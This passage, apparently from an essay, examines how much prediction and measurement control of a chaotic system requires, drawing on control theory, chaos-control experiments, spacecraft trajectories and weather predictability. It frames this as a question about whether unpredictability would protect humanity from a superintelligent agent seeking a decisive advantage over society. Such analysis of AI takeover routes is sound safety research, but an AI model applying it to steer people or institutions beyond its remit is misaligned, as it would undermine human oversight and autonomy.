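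- Do important goals need detailed forecasts? Dyson points out that the weather in New Jersey is chaotic but never reaches 45°C or falls to −30°C, and that nobody understands why chaos so often stays within limits like these. Someone designing a heating system for New Jersey needs only the limits. A general planning a landing on a particular day needs to know the weather on that day.
- What does hedging cost? An agent that prepares for every possibility spends resources on things that never happen, and this could be a minor expense or a ruinous one.
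- What can opponents do? Another LessWrong reader argues that people who watch closely and respond quickly could cancel out the interventions of a much more intelligent agent, unless it managed to disable them first. They would be harder still to steer if they based their choices on random numbers that the agent could not influence.
- Can an agent make society predictable, as the warehouse owner does with the floor? It might have to keep at it constantly. The same reader suggests that if an AI had to renew its influence over a person again and again, because the person's mind was chaotic, then a retreat in the countryside would be enough to escape it.
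- What does a decisive advantage require? If it takes one long plan in which every step has to work, unpredictability is a real protection for humanity. If it takes only slightly better decisions, made many times over, the protection is much weaker.

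## How much prediction control needs

In the LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson's post, one reader proposed calling chaotic systems "steerable systems". Small differences grow in these systems, so anyone who knows a system's state and rules can send it almost anywhere with a very weak push. Another reader objected that anyone who knew that much could simply predict the system, and that an agent can control a system only as far as the agent can predict it.

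The objection is ambiguous about how far ahead an agent must predict. An agent can control a system for longer than it could have forecast the system at the start. The objection is nearly true if it means only that the agent must predict what each intervention will do until it can intervene again, and control theorists have worked out how much prediction and measurement that takes.

### The cost of delay

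On Heninger's pinball table, errors grow at least fivefold at each bounce, and a player's forecasts last only about three bounces. Yet a player with a magnet can keep the ball near its path indefinitely by nudging it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of that path after every bounce.

Now suppose the equipment is slow, and each push arrives three bounces after the measurement it is based on. The player has to predict where the ball will be by then. Over three bounces, an error of 0.1 mm grows 125-fold to 12.5 mm, more than half a disk's 2 cm radius. With one more bounce of delay, the error would be 62.5 mm and the player would lose the ball.

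A more precise measurement can make up for a slow push. If the player measured the ball's position to within 0.8 micrometres, the error would again be a tenth of a millimetre when the push arrived. Either way, the forecast only has to cover the time between the measurement and the moment the correction takes effect.

### Paying by the bounce

Suppose the player knows only that the ball is somewhere in a strip 1 mm wide, and a bounce widens the strip to 5 mm. A camera then shows which part of the strip the ball is in, and the magnet shifts that part back onto the intended path. If the camera can distinguish four equal parts, each is 1.25 mm wide, so the uncertainty grows by a quarter at every bounce and the player eventually loses the ball. If it can distinguish five, each is 1 mm wide and the uncertainty stays the same. The player therefore has to measure log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information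 per bounce to keep the uncertainty from growing.

This is a simple case of the data-rate theorem. In general, errors may grow in some directions and shrink in others. Keeping the system stable requires more bits per step than the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the growth factors in the directions where errors grow. Directions in which errors shrink by themselves add nothing to this requirement. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), several researchers proved versions of the theorem for systems without noise, and Tatikonda and Mitter proved a more general one. *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) covers systems with random disturbances.

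A forecaster needs the same 2.3 bits per bounce, because predicting each additional bounce takes a starting measurement five times finer. But the forecaster has to get all the bits in advance, from a single measurement. Twelve bounces take about 28 bits, which corresponds to the width of an atom. A thousand bounces would take about 2,300 bits, or a starting position correct to some 700 decimal places, which no instrument could measure. The player with the magnet gets the same 2,300 bits from a thousand crude measurements. This is the main reason intervening can work even when forecasting is impossible.

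An engineer can use the theorem to determine whether errors will stay bounded, but not how small they will be. The theorem is about linear systems, where doubling an error doubles its effect. For a nonlinear system, the same formula gives the rate needed to hold it at a balance point, using the growth factors near that point.

Two other assumptions of the classical versions matter in practice. One, as *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) points out, is that the controller always knows the growth rate perfectly. The other is that measurements arrive without errors. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that over a noisy link that can't carry any message with complete certainty, very large errors remain possible even with enough capacity. The probability of an error falls with its size much more slowly than it would on a bell curve.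 Occasional large errors may be tolerable in a thermostat, but not in a plan that a single one would ruin.

### One bit removes at most one bit

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that also covers nonlinear systems. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers it would take to pin down a system's state. Their bound is

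ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

Here ΔH_closed is the uncertainty that a feedback controller can remove, ΔH_open is the most that a controller could remove without measuring the system, and I is the information the controller gathers by measuring it. So each bit of information lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

They illustrate this with a two-state system, like a light switch. Suppose the switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Flipping it without looking achieves nothing, because it is still equally likely to be on or off. Looking once gives the controller one bit of information, which is enough to make sure the switch ends up off.

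If the controller had a button that turned the switch off whatever its position, it would not need to look at the switch. Actions like this send many states to the same one, and the ΔH_open term in the bound covers them. A pinball flipper that brings the ball to rest does something similar.

No such action is available among the disks. Every push leaves the ball in a region where errors grow, so ΔH_open is negative and the player has to measure just to keep the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd worked this out for a method of controlling chaos that physicists published in 1990. By their result, if errors grow fivefold, the player must measure the ball's position to within a fifth of a strip's width to keep the ball in that strip.

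*Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) notes that limits derived from information theory apply to any stabilizing controller, however clever, that acts only on what has already happened, including one that learns. Touchette and Lloyd's analysis was narrower. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves memory, learning and adaptation for future work.

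*Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves that a controller must receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if control stopped, even if the controller can use everything it has ever seen or done. For example, if a switch flips at random once a second on average, keeping it in the right position 70% of the time takes at least half a bit per second. Keeping it there 90% of the time takes at least 2.5 bits per second, and 99% takes at least 6.5. The minimum rises without limit as the target approaches 100%.

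Rough control can require very little information. Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that bacteria navigate up a chemical gradient using on the order of a hundredth of a bit per second. *E. coli* does this by alternating straight runs with random turns, and turning less often when conditions are improving. It tends to reach food without forecasting where it will be in a minute.

### Knowing one's own strength

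So far the player has known exactly what the magnet would do. *The uncertainty threshold principle* (Athans, Ku and Gershwin, 1977) showed that control has a limit when the system's response is uncertain. If the effect of the controller's pushes varies too much, even perfect measurements don't help.

Let x be the ball's error now and u the push that the player orders. The next error is

x′ = 5x + bu

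where b is the strength of the magnet. It averages 1 but varies at random from one bounce to the next, with standard deviation s. The player measures x perfectly and pushes back in proportion to it, so u = −kx for some number k. The error is then multiplied by (5 − kb) at each bounce. The average of the square of this factor is

E[(5 − kb)²] = 25 − 10k + k²(1 + s²)

The best choice is k = 5/(1 + s²), which brings the average squared error down to 25s²/(1 + s²). The error shrinks only if this is less than 1, which requires 24s² < 1. So s has to be less than 1/√24, or about 20% of the average push.

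This is because an error of 1 mm grows to 5 mm in one bounce, and the player tries to cancel it with a 5 mm push. If the push is 20% too weak, it leaves an error of 1 mm, the same as before the bounce.

The limit gets much tighter when the player can't act often:

| Player corrects the ball | Growth between corrections | Least information per correction | Largest random variation in the push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
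| After every bounce | 5-fold | 2.3 bits | 20% |
| After every second bounce | 25-fold | 4.6 bits | 4% |
| After every third bounce | 125-fold | 7.0 bits | 0.8% |

Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, give a proof that also covers growth rates that vary at random. If the growth factor averages five but has a standard deviation of more than one, independent of the push, then even a perfectly reliable magnet can't stabilise the average squared error with proportional corrections. (They also found a trap for impatient planners. An agent that gives less weight to future costs can have an optimal policy under which its errors nevertheless grow without limit.)

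Intelligence helps with some of this uncertainty. If the magnet were always 30% too weak, a good player would notice after a push or two and order bigger ones. The threshold applies to variation that is new at each step, so earlier pushes give no information about the next one. A superintelligence might face less of this variation, because some of what looks random to people may have causes that it can measure, but further thought would not help with the rest.

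The 20% figure is for the average squared error, which a few huge errors can dominate. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) gives limits for weaker kinds of stability. By a rough calculation from its formula, the weakest kind fails at a variation of about 40% if the magnet's strength follows a bell curve. Between 20% and 40%, the player can keep the ball close to its path nearly all the time, but the rare failures are so large that the average squared error grows without limit. Above 40%, the error eventually passes any bound, whatever the player does.

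Ku and colleagues were writing for economists, some of whom had proposed models like this because a policy's effects vary unpredictably from year to year. Anyone trying to steer an economy or a political movement probably doesn't know the effect of the next action to within 20%. But errors in an economy may not grow fivefold between decisions. By the same calculation, the effect of an action can vary by 58% if errors double between decisions, and by more than 200% if they grow by a tenth. An agent that acts often enough to keep this growth small can therefore succeed even if it knows the effects of its actions only roughly.

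### Planning a few steps ahead

Engineers often use short forecasts in receding-horizon planning, also known as model predictive control. The controller measures the current state, gets a forecast of the next few disturbances, and works out the best sequence of actions for that period. It carries out only the first action, then measures again and makes a new plan.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, calculated how much a longer forecast is worth to such a planner. To apply their result to the pinball table, suppose that someone jolts the table at every bounce, and the player gets exact advance notice of the next few jolts. The next error is 5x + u + w, where w is the jolt. The cost of each bounce is x² + u², so the player wants small errors and small pushes. If the jolts are independent, average zero and have a mean square of 1 mm², their formula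 gives these costs:

| Jolts known in advance | Average cost per bounce (mm²) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 25.04 |
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.040 |
| All of them | 0.040 |

Without notice, the player sees a jolt's effect only afterward and has to cancel an error that the next bounce multiplies by five. With notice of one jolt, the player can cancel it as it lands. With notice of two, the player can push one bounce early with a fifth of the force and let the table multiply the push, as von Neumann hoped to do with the weather. Each further jolt known in advance reduces the total penalty by about a twenty-seventh as much as the one before. Over a million bounces, perfect foresight would bring the total penalty down to about 40,000, and with notice of four jolts it would be about 46 higher.

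Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, the benefit of extending a forecast shrinks exponentially as the forecast gets longer, at a rate that depends on the system. To keep total performance within a fixed margin of what perfect foresight would achieve, the forecast needs to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. In their simulation of an object following a figure of eight for 200 steps despite random noise, the gap from perfect foresight also shrank exponentially with longer forecasts. Their bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the disturbances, but they assume the planner sees the adversary's next few moves exactly, which a real adversary would try to prevent.

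These results assume a linear system that the planner knows perfectly, a penalty that rises with the square of the error, and exact forecasts. They also put no limit on how strongly the planner can act, which may be the most important assumption. A loaded oil tanker takes a few kilometres to stop, so its captain has to look a few kilometres ahead. An agent with only weak influence over a system needs longer forecasts for the same reason, and so does an agent about to do something it can't undo.

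The method also relies on some long-range knowledge. To compare sequences of actions, the planner has to evaluate the final position of each one. Yu and colleagues use a formula that adds up the expected penalty for everything that comes later. A chess player similarly calculates a few moves ahead and then judges the resulting position by experience. This doesn't require a forecast of particular events, but it does require knowing which positions are good. That is easy in pinball, where closer to the path is better, but it might be most of the difficulty in a struggle for power.

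### Control without looking

A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over. But if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, the pendulum stays upright and returns to upright after a small knock. No sensor measures which way it is leaning. The physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained the effect in 1951.

Accelerating the pivot upwards tips a leaning pendulum further over, and accelerating it downwards pulls the pendulum back towards upright. These effects would cancel if the angle stayed the same, but the shaking makes the pendulum wobble, so it leans slightly more during the pull back than during the tipping. This gives the pull back more leverage, and over a full cycle the pendulum gets a small net pull towards upright.

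For a light rod with a weight at the end and a small, fast vibration, this pull overcomes gravity if the pivot's top speed exceeds √(2gL), where L is the length of the rod and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is the speed an object reaches by falling a distance L. For a 20 cm pendulum it is about 2 metres per second. A pivot that moves 1 cm either side of its midpoint reaches that speed at about 32 vibrations per second.

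The motor is consistent with the data-rate theorem, which requires information only for directions in which errors grow. The motor changes the system so that small errors no longer grow. But this method limits where the pendulum can be held, since vertical shaking can hold it upright but not at an angle of 40 degrees.

The pendulum is a counterexample to the claim that control can't exceed prediction, if prediction means forecasting the system's state. The motor works without a forecast of the pendulum's angle, even for the next hundredth of a second. But whoever built the machine had to know what shaking would do. Any agent needs to know the effects of its actions in this way. Unless it can find an action that corrects errors without measuring them, it also needs fast measurements and a forecast that stays accurate until its next correction takes effect. It doesn't need to know where the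 system would have gone on its own in the long run.

An agent does need to stay in contact with the system it controls. A reader in the same discussion accepted that an agent could steer a chaotic system, but only by continuing to intervene, because the system will stop doing what the agent wants once contact is lost. The pendulum falls soon after the motor stops, and a pinball player whose camera fails can control the ball for only about three more bounces.

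## Steering chaotic systems with small pushes, in the laboratory and in spaceflight

Before 1990, physicists paid almost no attention to the general problem of controlling chaos. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that someone who can adjust one setting of a chaotic system, such as a voltage or a magnetic field, may be able to hold the system in a regular motion. The adjustments can be very small, but they have to continue.

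A chaotic system typically has infinitely many motions that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. For example, a pinball could bounce back and forth between two of Heninger's disks, along the line that joins their centres. This is an unstable periodic orbit. Any error in the ball's aim, however small, would soon grow until the ball left the orbit.

A system that stays chaotic also passes close to each of its periodic orbits sooner or later, without any help. Someone who wants a particular orbit can therefore wait for it. The method of Ott and his colleagues goes as follows:

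1. Record the system for a while, find stretches that nearly repeat, and choose a periodic orbit worth having.
2. Work out from the records how errors behave near that orbit. In the simplest case, they grow along one direction and shrink along another. Then change the setting a little and see how far the orbit moves.
3. Leave the system alone until it comes close to the orbit.
4. Change the setting by just enough to cancel the error along the unstable direction. The remaining error lies along the stable direction and shrinks by itself.
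5. Measure again on the next pass, and correct again if necessary.

In *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, Dubé and Després (2000) compare this kind of control to bringing a ball bearing to rest on a saddle. The ball rolls towards the middle from the front or back, but falls off at the sides. The controller shifts the saddle slightly sideways to put the ball on the line leading to the middle, then lets it roll.

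### A worked example

The logistic map is a one-line equation that biologists use as a simple model of an animal population. If x is this year's population as a share of the largest possible, next year's is

x′ = r x (1 − x)

where r is the growth rate. Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, use it to explain the method, with r = 3.8, which makes the population chaotic. One value, x\* = 1 − 1/r ≈ 0.7368, would repeat every year, but errors near it grow 1.8-fold each year.

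Suppose that x comes within 0.001 of this value, at 0.7378. Nine years later, an uncontrolled population would be at about 0.52. The controller can prevent this by changing the growth rate for a year by

Δr = r (2x\* − 1)(x − x\*) / [x\*(1 − x\*)] ≈ 9.3 (x − x\*)

Here that means raising r from 3.8 to about 3.809, or a quarter of one percent. The next year's population is then within 0.00001 of x\*, so the following correction can be about a hundred times smaller.

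Limiting the controller to smaller corrections means a longer wait before it can act. If it can change r by at most 1%, it can act only when x is within about 0.004 of x\*. The population ranges from about 0.18 to 0.95, so if it spent equal time in every part of that range, it would come that close to x\* about once in 94 years. Halving the largest allowed change would double the average wait.

Ott and colleagues tested their method on the Hénon map, a chaotic system with two variables. They tried many limits on the size of the correction, and for each one they started the system from 128 random points and measured how long it took to come under control. The average waits roughly matched their theory, in which a limit ten times smaller makes the wait about fifteen times longer. Individual waits follow an exponential distribution, so about one in twenty is more than three times the average.

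The physicists also added random noise and ran the system for 1,500 steps. Noise does no harm if the corrections can always cancel it. If an occasional kick is too large to cancel, the system leaves the orbit and wanders chaotically until it returns, and the controller then stabilizes it again. In their simulations, the system escaped less often when the noise was weaker. The method doesn't work when large kicks are frequent.

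Ott and colleagues argue that chaos can be an advantage for control. A small change to an ordinary machine changes its behavior only slightly, but a chaotic machine has many different motions available, and the controller can switch between them with small changes. Dubé and Després held the logistic map in patterns that repeated every 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 steps in turn, for 2,000 steps each, and never changed r by more than a thousandth.

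### From simulations to experiments

The first experiment followed within months. Mark Spano and two colleagues used the method on a magnetoelastic ribbon, a thin metal strip whose stiffness depends on the surrounding magnetic field. They had no equations for the ribbon's motion. They held the ribbon in a motion that repeated every cycle or every two cycles by slightly varying one setting, and they switched between the two motions at will. Ott and Spano (1995), in an article also titled *Controlling Chaos*, describe the apparent paradox that the sensitivity which prevents long-range prediction also makes control by tiny pushes possible.

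By 2000, researchers had controlled chaos in lasers, electronic circuits, chemical reactions, a loop of heated fluid and a rabbit's heart, according to Boccaletti and colleagues. (Dubé and Després also list finance among the reported applications, with the note "not confirmed!")

Some of these experiments used simpler methods. One method compares the system's present state with its state one period earlier, and pushes in proportion to the difference. The experimenter needs to know how long the wanted orbit takes to repeat, but not where it is. Once the system repeats itself, the difference is zero and the pushing stops.

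Because the waits could be long, physicists used targeting, which applies small pushes to bring the system to the wanted orbit sooner. Boccaletti and colleagues report that good targeting can shorten the wait by orders of magnitude. For example, suppose that errors double at each step and the target takes up a thousandth of the system's range. Without pushes, the system takes about 1,000 steps to reach the target by chance. The effect of a push also doubles at each step, so a push of a thousandth of the range has an effect as large as the whole range after ten steps. Some push of that size or smaller will therefore bring the system to the target in ten steps.

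The controller's uncertainty doubles at each step too. To hit a target ten steps ahead with a single push, the controller must know the starting position to better than a millionth of the range. But if it measures and corrects at every step, it needs to know the position only to within a few ten-thousandths of the range.

### A comet, the Moon and the solar wind

Space agencies were using this kind of sensitivity before Ott and his colleagues published their method. A spacecraft pulled by the gravity of only one body can follow the same ellipse indefinitely, but the pull of a second large body can make its path irregular. Where the two pulls nearly balance, a small difference in position can determine which body the spacecraft ends up orbiting, so paths that start close together separate quickly. The mathematician Henri Poincaré found this sensitivity in a simplified three-body problem in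 1890.

In 1978 NASA launched the spacecraft ISEE-3 to study the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun. Farquhar and Muhonen describe its 100-day journey to a halo orbit, a loop around a point about 1.5 million km from the Earth in the direction of the Sun. A spacecraft there can keep pace with the Earth as both circle the Sun, but the orbit is unstable, like those that Ott and his colleagues later stabilised.

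Engineers kept ISEE-3 there for about four years. According to eoPortal, this took fifteen thruster burns, on average 82 days apart. Each burn changed the spacecraft's speed by about 2 metres per second, for a total of 30 metres per second. That is about 1% of the change in speed needed to leave low Earth orbit for the Moon.

In a standard calculation for motion near the balance point, errors grow by a factor of 2.7 about every 23 days, or about 35-fold between burns. *Trajectory determination support and analysis for ISEE-3 from halo orbit to escape* (1984) reports that trackers could locate the spacecraft to within 0.1 to 10 km. An uncorrected error of 10 km would grow to 100,000 km in about seven months. The engineers therefore controlled ISEE-3 for several times longer than they could have predicted its uncorrected path.

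They also used the instability to send it to a comet. Robert Farquhar, the project's flight director, worked out a route from the halo orbit to Giacobini-Zinner, which no spacecraft had been built to visit. Brandt explains in *The International Cometary Explorer (ICE) Mission to Comets Giacobini-Zinner and Halley* that ISEE-3 carried 94 kg of propellant in case the launch rocket put it badly off course. The launch went well, which left a large surplus for the trip.

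ISEE-3 left the halo orbit on 10 June 1982. Space College's *ISEE-3 MIssion Description and Resources, NASA GSFC NSSDC* counts fifteen burns, only four of them planned, and five flybys of the Moon before the spacecraft escaped the Earth-Moon system. Each flyby magnified the effect of earlier burns, because a slightly closer approach to the Moon bends the path much more. The last flyby, in December 1983, passed only 120 km above the lunar surface. The spacecraft reached the comet in September 1985, and *The Flight of ISEE-3/ICE* (Farquhar, 1998) records this as the first encounter with a comet.

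The planners could not predict exactly where the comet's tail would be, because it wags as the solar wind changes. According to Brandt, they chose to cross it 10,000 km behind the nucleus, where they calculated a 99% chance of hitting the tail.

(After the encounter, controllers used a few more burns in 1986 to aim the spacecraft at a lunar flyby on 10 August 2014. They could aim 28 years ahead because an orbit around the Sun, far from any planet, is much calmer than the region it had left. It did return to the Earth's neighbourhood in 2014.)

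Japan's Hiten spacecraft had the opposite problem. It had too little fuel to enter lunar orbit by the usual route, a Hohmann transfer, in which a spacecraft coasts to the Moon in a few days and brakes hard when it arrives. Edward Belbruno and James Miller, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found another route that took about five months. *Ballistic Lunar Capture Transfers Using The Fuzzy Boundary And Solar Perturbations* (Belbruno, 1994) gives the arrival date as 2 October 1991.

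A route of this kind goes about 1.5 million km from the Earth, roughly four times as far as the Moon. There the Sun's gravity gradually reshapes the spacecraft's orbit until it meets the Moon at a low relative speed. The Moon can then capture it without a braking burn, but the capture is unstable, and the spacecraft needs a later burn to settle into a low orbit.

Belbruno and Carrico (2000), in *Calculation of Weak Stability Boundary Ballistic Lunar Transfer Trajectories*, estimate that this reduces the change in speed needed for lunar capture by about 25%, but the flight takes about 90 days. In some circumstances the saving could double the payload. Two NASA papers give similar figures. *An investigation into critical aspects of a new form of low energy lunar transfer* finds savings of 150 to 222 metres per second, and *A method for the construction of a lunar transfer trajectory using ballistic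 capture* finds savings of 100 to 200 metres per second, or 5 to 10% of the propellant.

The same sensitivity makes such routes hard to find. Belbruno and Carrico explain that designers at first had to calculate backwards from the Moon, trying tiny variations in the arrival until one led back to the Earth. In 1996 Belbruno's work led to a method that calculates forwards from the Earth, adjusts only the speed and angle of departure, and usually finds a route in about six attempts. Searches have since become much wider. According to *Constructing Four-Body Ballistic Lunar Transfers via Analytical Energy Conditions* (2025), other researchers mapped the fuel use and duration of two-burn routes to the Moon lasting up to 200 days, and found that most of the low-energy ones end in this kind of capture.

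Hiten is perhaps the best example here of what extra intelligence can achieve in a chaotic system. Belbruno and Miller found a route that other people had missed, which made a previously impossible task possible with the fuel and thrusters the spacecraft already had.

NASA's Genesis mission used such a route from the start. Its designers wanted it to collect solar wind for two years near the balance point on the sunward side of the Earth, and then bring the samples to Utah in daylight. A direct return would have brought it back at the wrong time of day, so they sent it around a second balance point on the far side of the Earth. Koon, Lo and colleagues explain that natural pathways connect the two regions, so the transfer needs no planned burns. The only planned burn in the three-year design, when the spacecraft entered its halo orbit, changed its velocity by less than 6 metres per second.

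Genesis still needed unplanned corrections, because no rocket launches a spacecraft at exactly the right speed. In another paper on the mission, Koon, Lo and colleagues studied how the fuel needed for these corrections depends on the size of the launch error and how soon the first correction comes. A sensitive route also leaves little freedom over timing. When NASA postponed the launch from February 2001 to that summer, the designers had to redo the trajectory completely (Barden, Wilson and colleagues, *Summer Launch Options for the Genesis Mission*, 2001).

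### When small pushes are enough

Dyson objected to von Neumann that a small push only turns one chaotic motion into another, which is true of a single push. With only one correction, ISEE-3 would have drifted out of its halo orbit within months, but fifteen corrections kept it there for about four years. Dubé and Després describe Dyson's view as the traditional wisdom until 1990, and write that the ribbon experiment made von Neumann's dream a reality. That overstates the result, because von Neumann dreamed of controlling the atmosphere, which can go wrong in vastly more ways than a metal ribbon.

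Small pushes also limit a controller to things the system could do anyway. The method of Ott and colleagues, for example, uses orbits that exist before anyone intervenes. A controller restricted to tiny pushes might choose between one ordinary New Jersey summer and another, but it could not produce the 45°C day that Dyson says never comes there. To do that, it would have to change the system itself, which generally takes much more force.

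Boccaletti and colleagues point out that small adjustments to the controller's setting can't control an orbit if they move it only along its stable direction. A pinball player would have this problem if their magnet could speed up the ball but never push it sideways.

The spacecraft engineers had unusually good conditions. They knew the law of gravity and the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon very precisely. There is also little noise in space, and errors took weeks to grow. The trackers normally used 21 days of data at a time, which would be far too slow for controlling the hot gas in a fusion reactor.

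Poorer information can make control fail even in simple systems. Dubé and Després simulated the Rössler system, which has three variables, and tried to control it using only the successive peaks of one of them. A formula that used the previous push as well as the present error kept the system under control for 5,000 steps. When they switched to a simpler formula that left out the previous push, they quickly lost control. A controller also has to keep relearning a system that changes over time, like Heninger and Johnson's pinball table with sliding disks.

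The number of dimensions matters most for the systems people care about. Suppose the controller can act only when the system is within a window covering 1% of its range in every direction. If the system wanders evenly through one dimension, it enters the window about once in 100 steps. In two dimensions it takes about 10,000 steps, and in ten it takes 10²⁰, or about three trillion years at one step per second. Waiting that long is impractical, so the controller must push the system to the target. Each additional unstable direction also increases the information the controller needs at every step, according to the data-rate theorem.

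Ott and colleagues expected similar methods to work in systems with many dimensions, and Boccaletti and colleagues describe ways to extend them. But ten years after the original paper, Boccaletti and colleagues still called control an open question for patterns spread out in space, such as turbulence or the disordered electrical waves of a fibrillating heart. Dubé and Després wrote that early euphoria about controlling the brain had given way to "a healthy skepticism", because living systems are noisy and may not be chaotic in the mathematical sense.

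Machine learning can help with the learning stage. By 2021, researchers had trained models on recorded data from simulated systems and used the predictions to push those systems into chosen motions, including new chaotic ones, without knowing their equations. They tested this on the Rössler system and Lorenz's simplified model of moving air, which have only three variables each. A superintelligence could presumably learn from less data and find better routes than people do. But in a system with thousands of unstable directions, it would still have to measure the error in each one and have a way to correct that error before it grew too large.

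## Whether better measurement lengthens the forecast

In ordinary chaos, each tenfold gain in precision adds the same amount of time to a forecast, as the horizon formula shows. In principle, then, better measurement can extend the forecast without limit. The errors in today's weather forecasts double roughly once a day, so starting with a tenth of the error would add log₂ 10, or about 3.3, days.

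Lorenz's 1969 paper *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* proposed that some fluids have a fixed forecast horizon, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error." He argued that the atmosphere is one of them.

### Gains that shrink

A storm system contains clouds, and the clouds contain small eddies. Lorenz noted that errors in the position and strength of a storm system double about every three days, errors in a single cloud double faster, and errors in an eddy faster still. The eddies, clouds and storm affect one another, so an error in an eddy leads to an error in a cloud and eventually in the storm.

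Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, works through the consequences with simple numbers. Suppose forecasters represent the atmosphere down to details 10 km across, and can forecast storms seven days ahead. They then halve the size of the smallest detail. The errors that remain are at smaller scales, where they grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds half as much again, so after n halvings the horizon is

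T = 7 (1 + ½ + ¼ + … + 1/2ⁿ) = 14 − 7/2ⁿ days

The table compares this with a system in which every halving adds 3.5 days.

| Halvings | Smallest detail | Horizon with equal gains (days) | Horizon with shrinking gains (days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 km | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 km | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 km | 14 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 1.25 km | 17.5 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 310 m | 24.5 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 10 m | 42 | 13.99 |

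The equations contain no randomness, so a forecaster who knew the starting state exactly could predict the weather forever. But with any error in that state, however small, the forecast fails within 14 days.

The sum is finite only if the gains shrink, which depends on how a fluid's energy is divided between large and small eddies. In the standard theory of three-dimensional turbulence, an eddy half as wide turns over in about 63% of the time. If the gains shrink at that rate, they add up to about 2.7 times the first one. If small eddies hold much less energy than that theory predicts, eddies of every size take equally long to turn over, the gains stay equal, and there is no ceiling. The atmosphere seems to follow the second pattern at large sizes and the first at small ones. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) notes that the atmosphere's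 energy falls steeply as eddies shrink to about 400 km, and more gently below that. Better measurement should therefore lengthen the forecast steadily at first, then by smaller and smaller amounts as it approaches Lorenz's ceiling.

Palmer wrote that nobody yet knew whether the ceiling follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Lorenz's calculation used a simplified model. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, point out that the model left out friction-like losses and the temperature contrasts that drive large storms, a criticism Lorenz later accepted. They trace the familiar two-week figure to a different source, a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer simulation.

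### Where the weather forecast levels off

Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulations. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang et al., 2019) estimated that starting with a tenth of today's error would lengthen useful forecasts outside the tropics from about ten days to up to about fifteen.

Selz and Craig tested directly for a limit on the forecast horizon. They ran ICON, a conventional weather model that solves the equations of physics, five times from slightly different starting states. They measured the horizon as the time the runs took to diverge by a set amount, and repeated this with ten sizes of starting error, from today's level down to a thousandth of it. The horizon lengthened steadily as the error fell to about a tenth of today's, as in ordinary chaos. Below that, smaller errors grew faster, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

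In their most detailed simulation, tiny differences grew fastest in areas of rain and storm clouds, and a measure of the difference in wind energy rose about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. In the usual account, the copies' clouds soon become unrelated, and the differences then spread outwards as waves and as air flowing from the cloud tops. After about two weeks, they reach planet-sized weather patterns.

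The figure of 12 to 13 days depends on how much disagreement a forecaster will tolerate, and it comes from runs on a fairly coarse 20-km grid. Running the detailed version for 45 days would have taken too much computing time. In an earlier study, five three-day forecasts at that level of detail took 1.3 million processor-hours. In other simulations, the limit was about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. No real forecast has started with a tenth of today's error, so nobody has been able to check the plateau against actual weather.

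### A month of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim claim to have found forecasts that stay accurate past the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from decades of weather records. With GraphCast, it is easy to calculate how each number in the starting state affects the error later on. So they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times.

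They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, and it cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times they fitted the first 32 days, and those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill until day 33.

The adjustments were about as large as the ordinary uncertainty in weather records. This suggests that forecasters could have had a month of warning if they had known the starting state a little better. Vonich and Hakim argue that if the atmosphere lost all trace of its starting state in two weeks, no choice of starting state should produce a forecast that tracks the real weather for a month. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

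However, they had to know the next month's weather already to find these starting states. They present the result as a proof that such states exist, and leave open whether anyone could identify one in time to use it.

A more basic worry is that the adjustments might be correcting flaws in GraphCast. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different neural network, Pangu-Weather. In four-day forecasts, the adjustments cut GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%.

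Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes the worry more serious. They left the starting state alone and adjusted the network, again to fit weather that had already happened. Tuning 1,536 parameters, in a network with about 36 million, cut the error at ten days by 71%. Tuning about 90,000 cut it by 86%, roughly as much as adjusting the starting state had. A close fit to a known outcome therefore doesn't show whether the error came from the measurements or the model.

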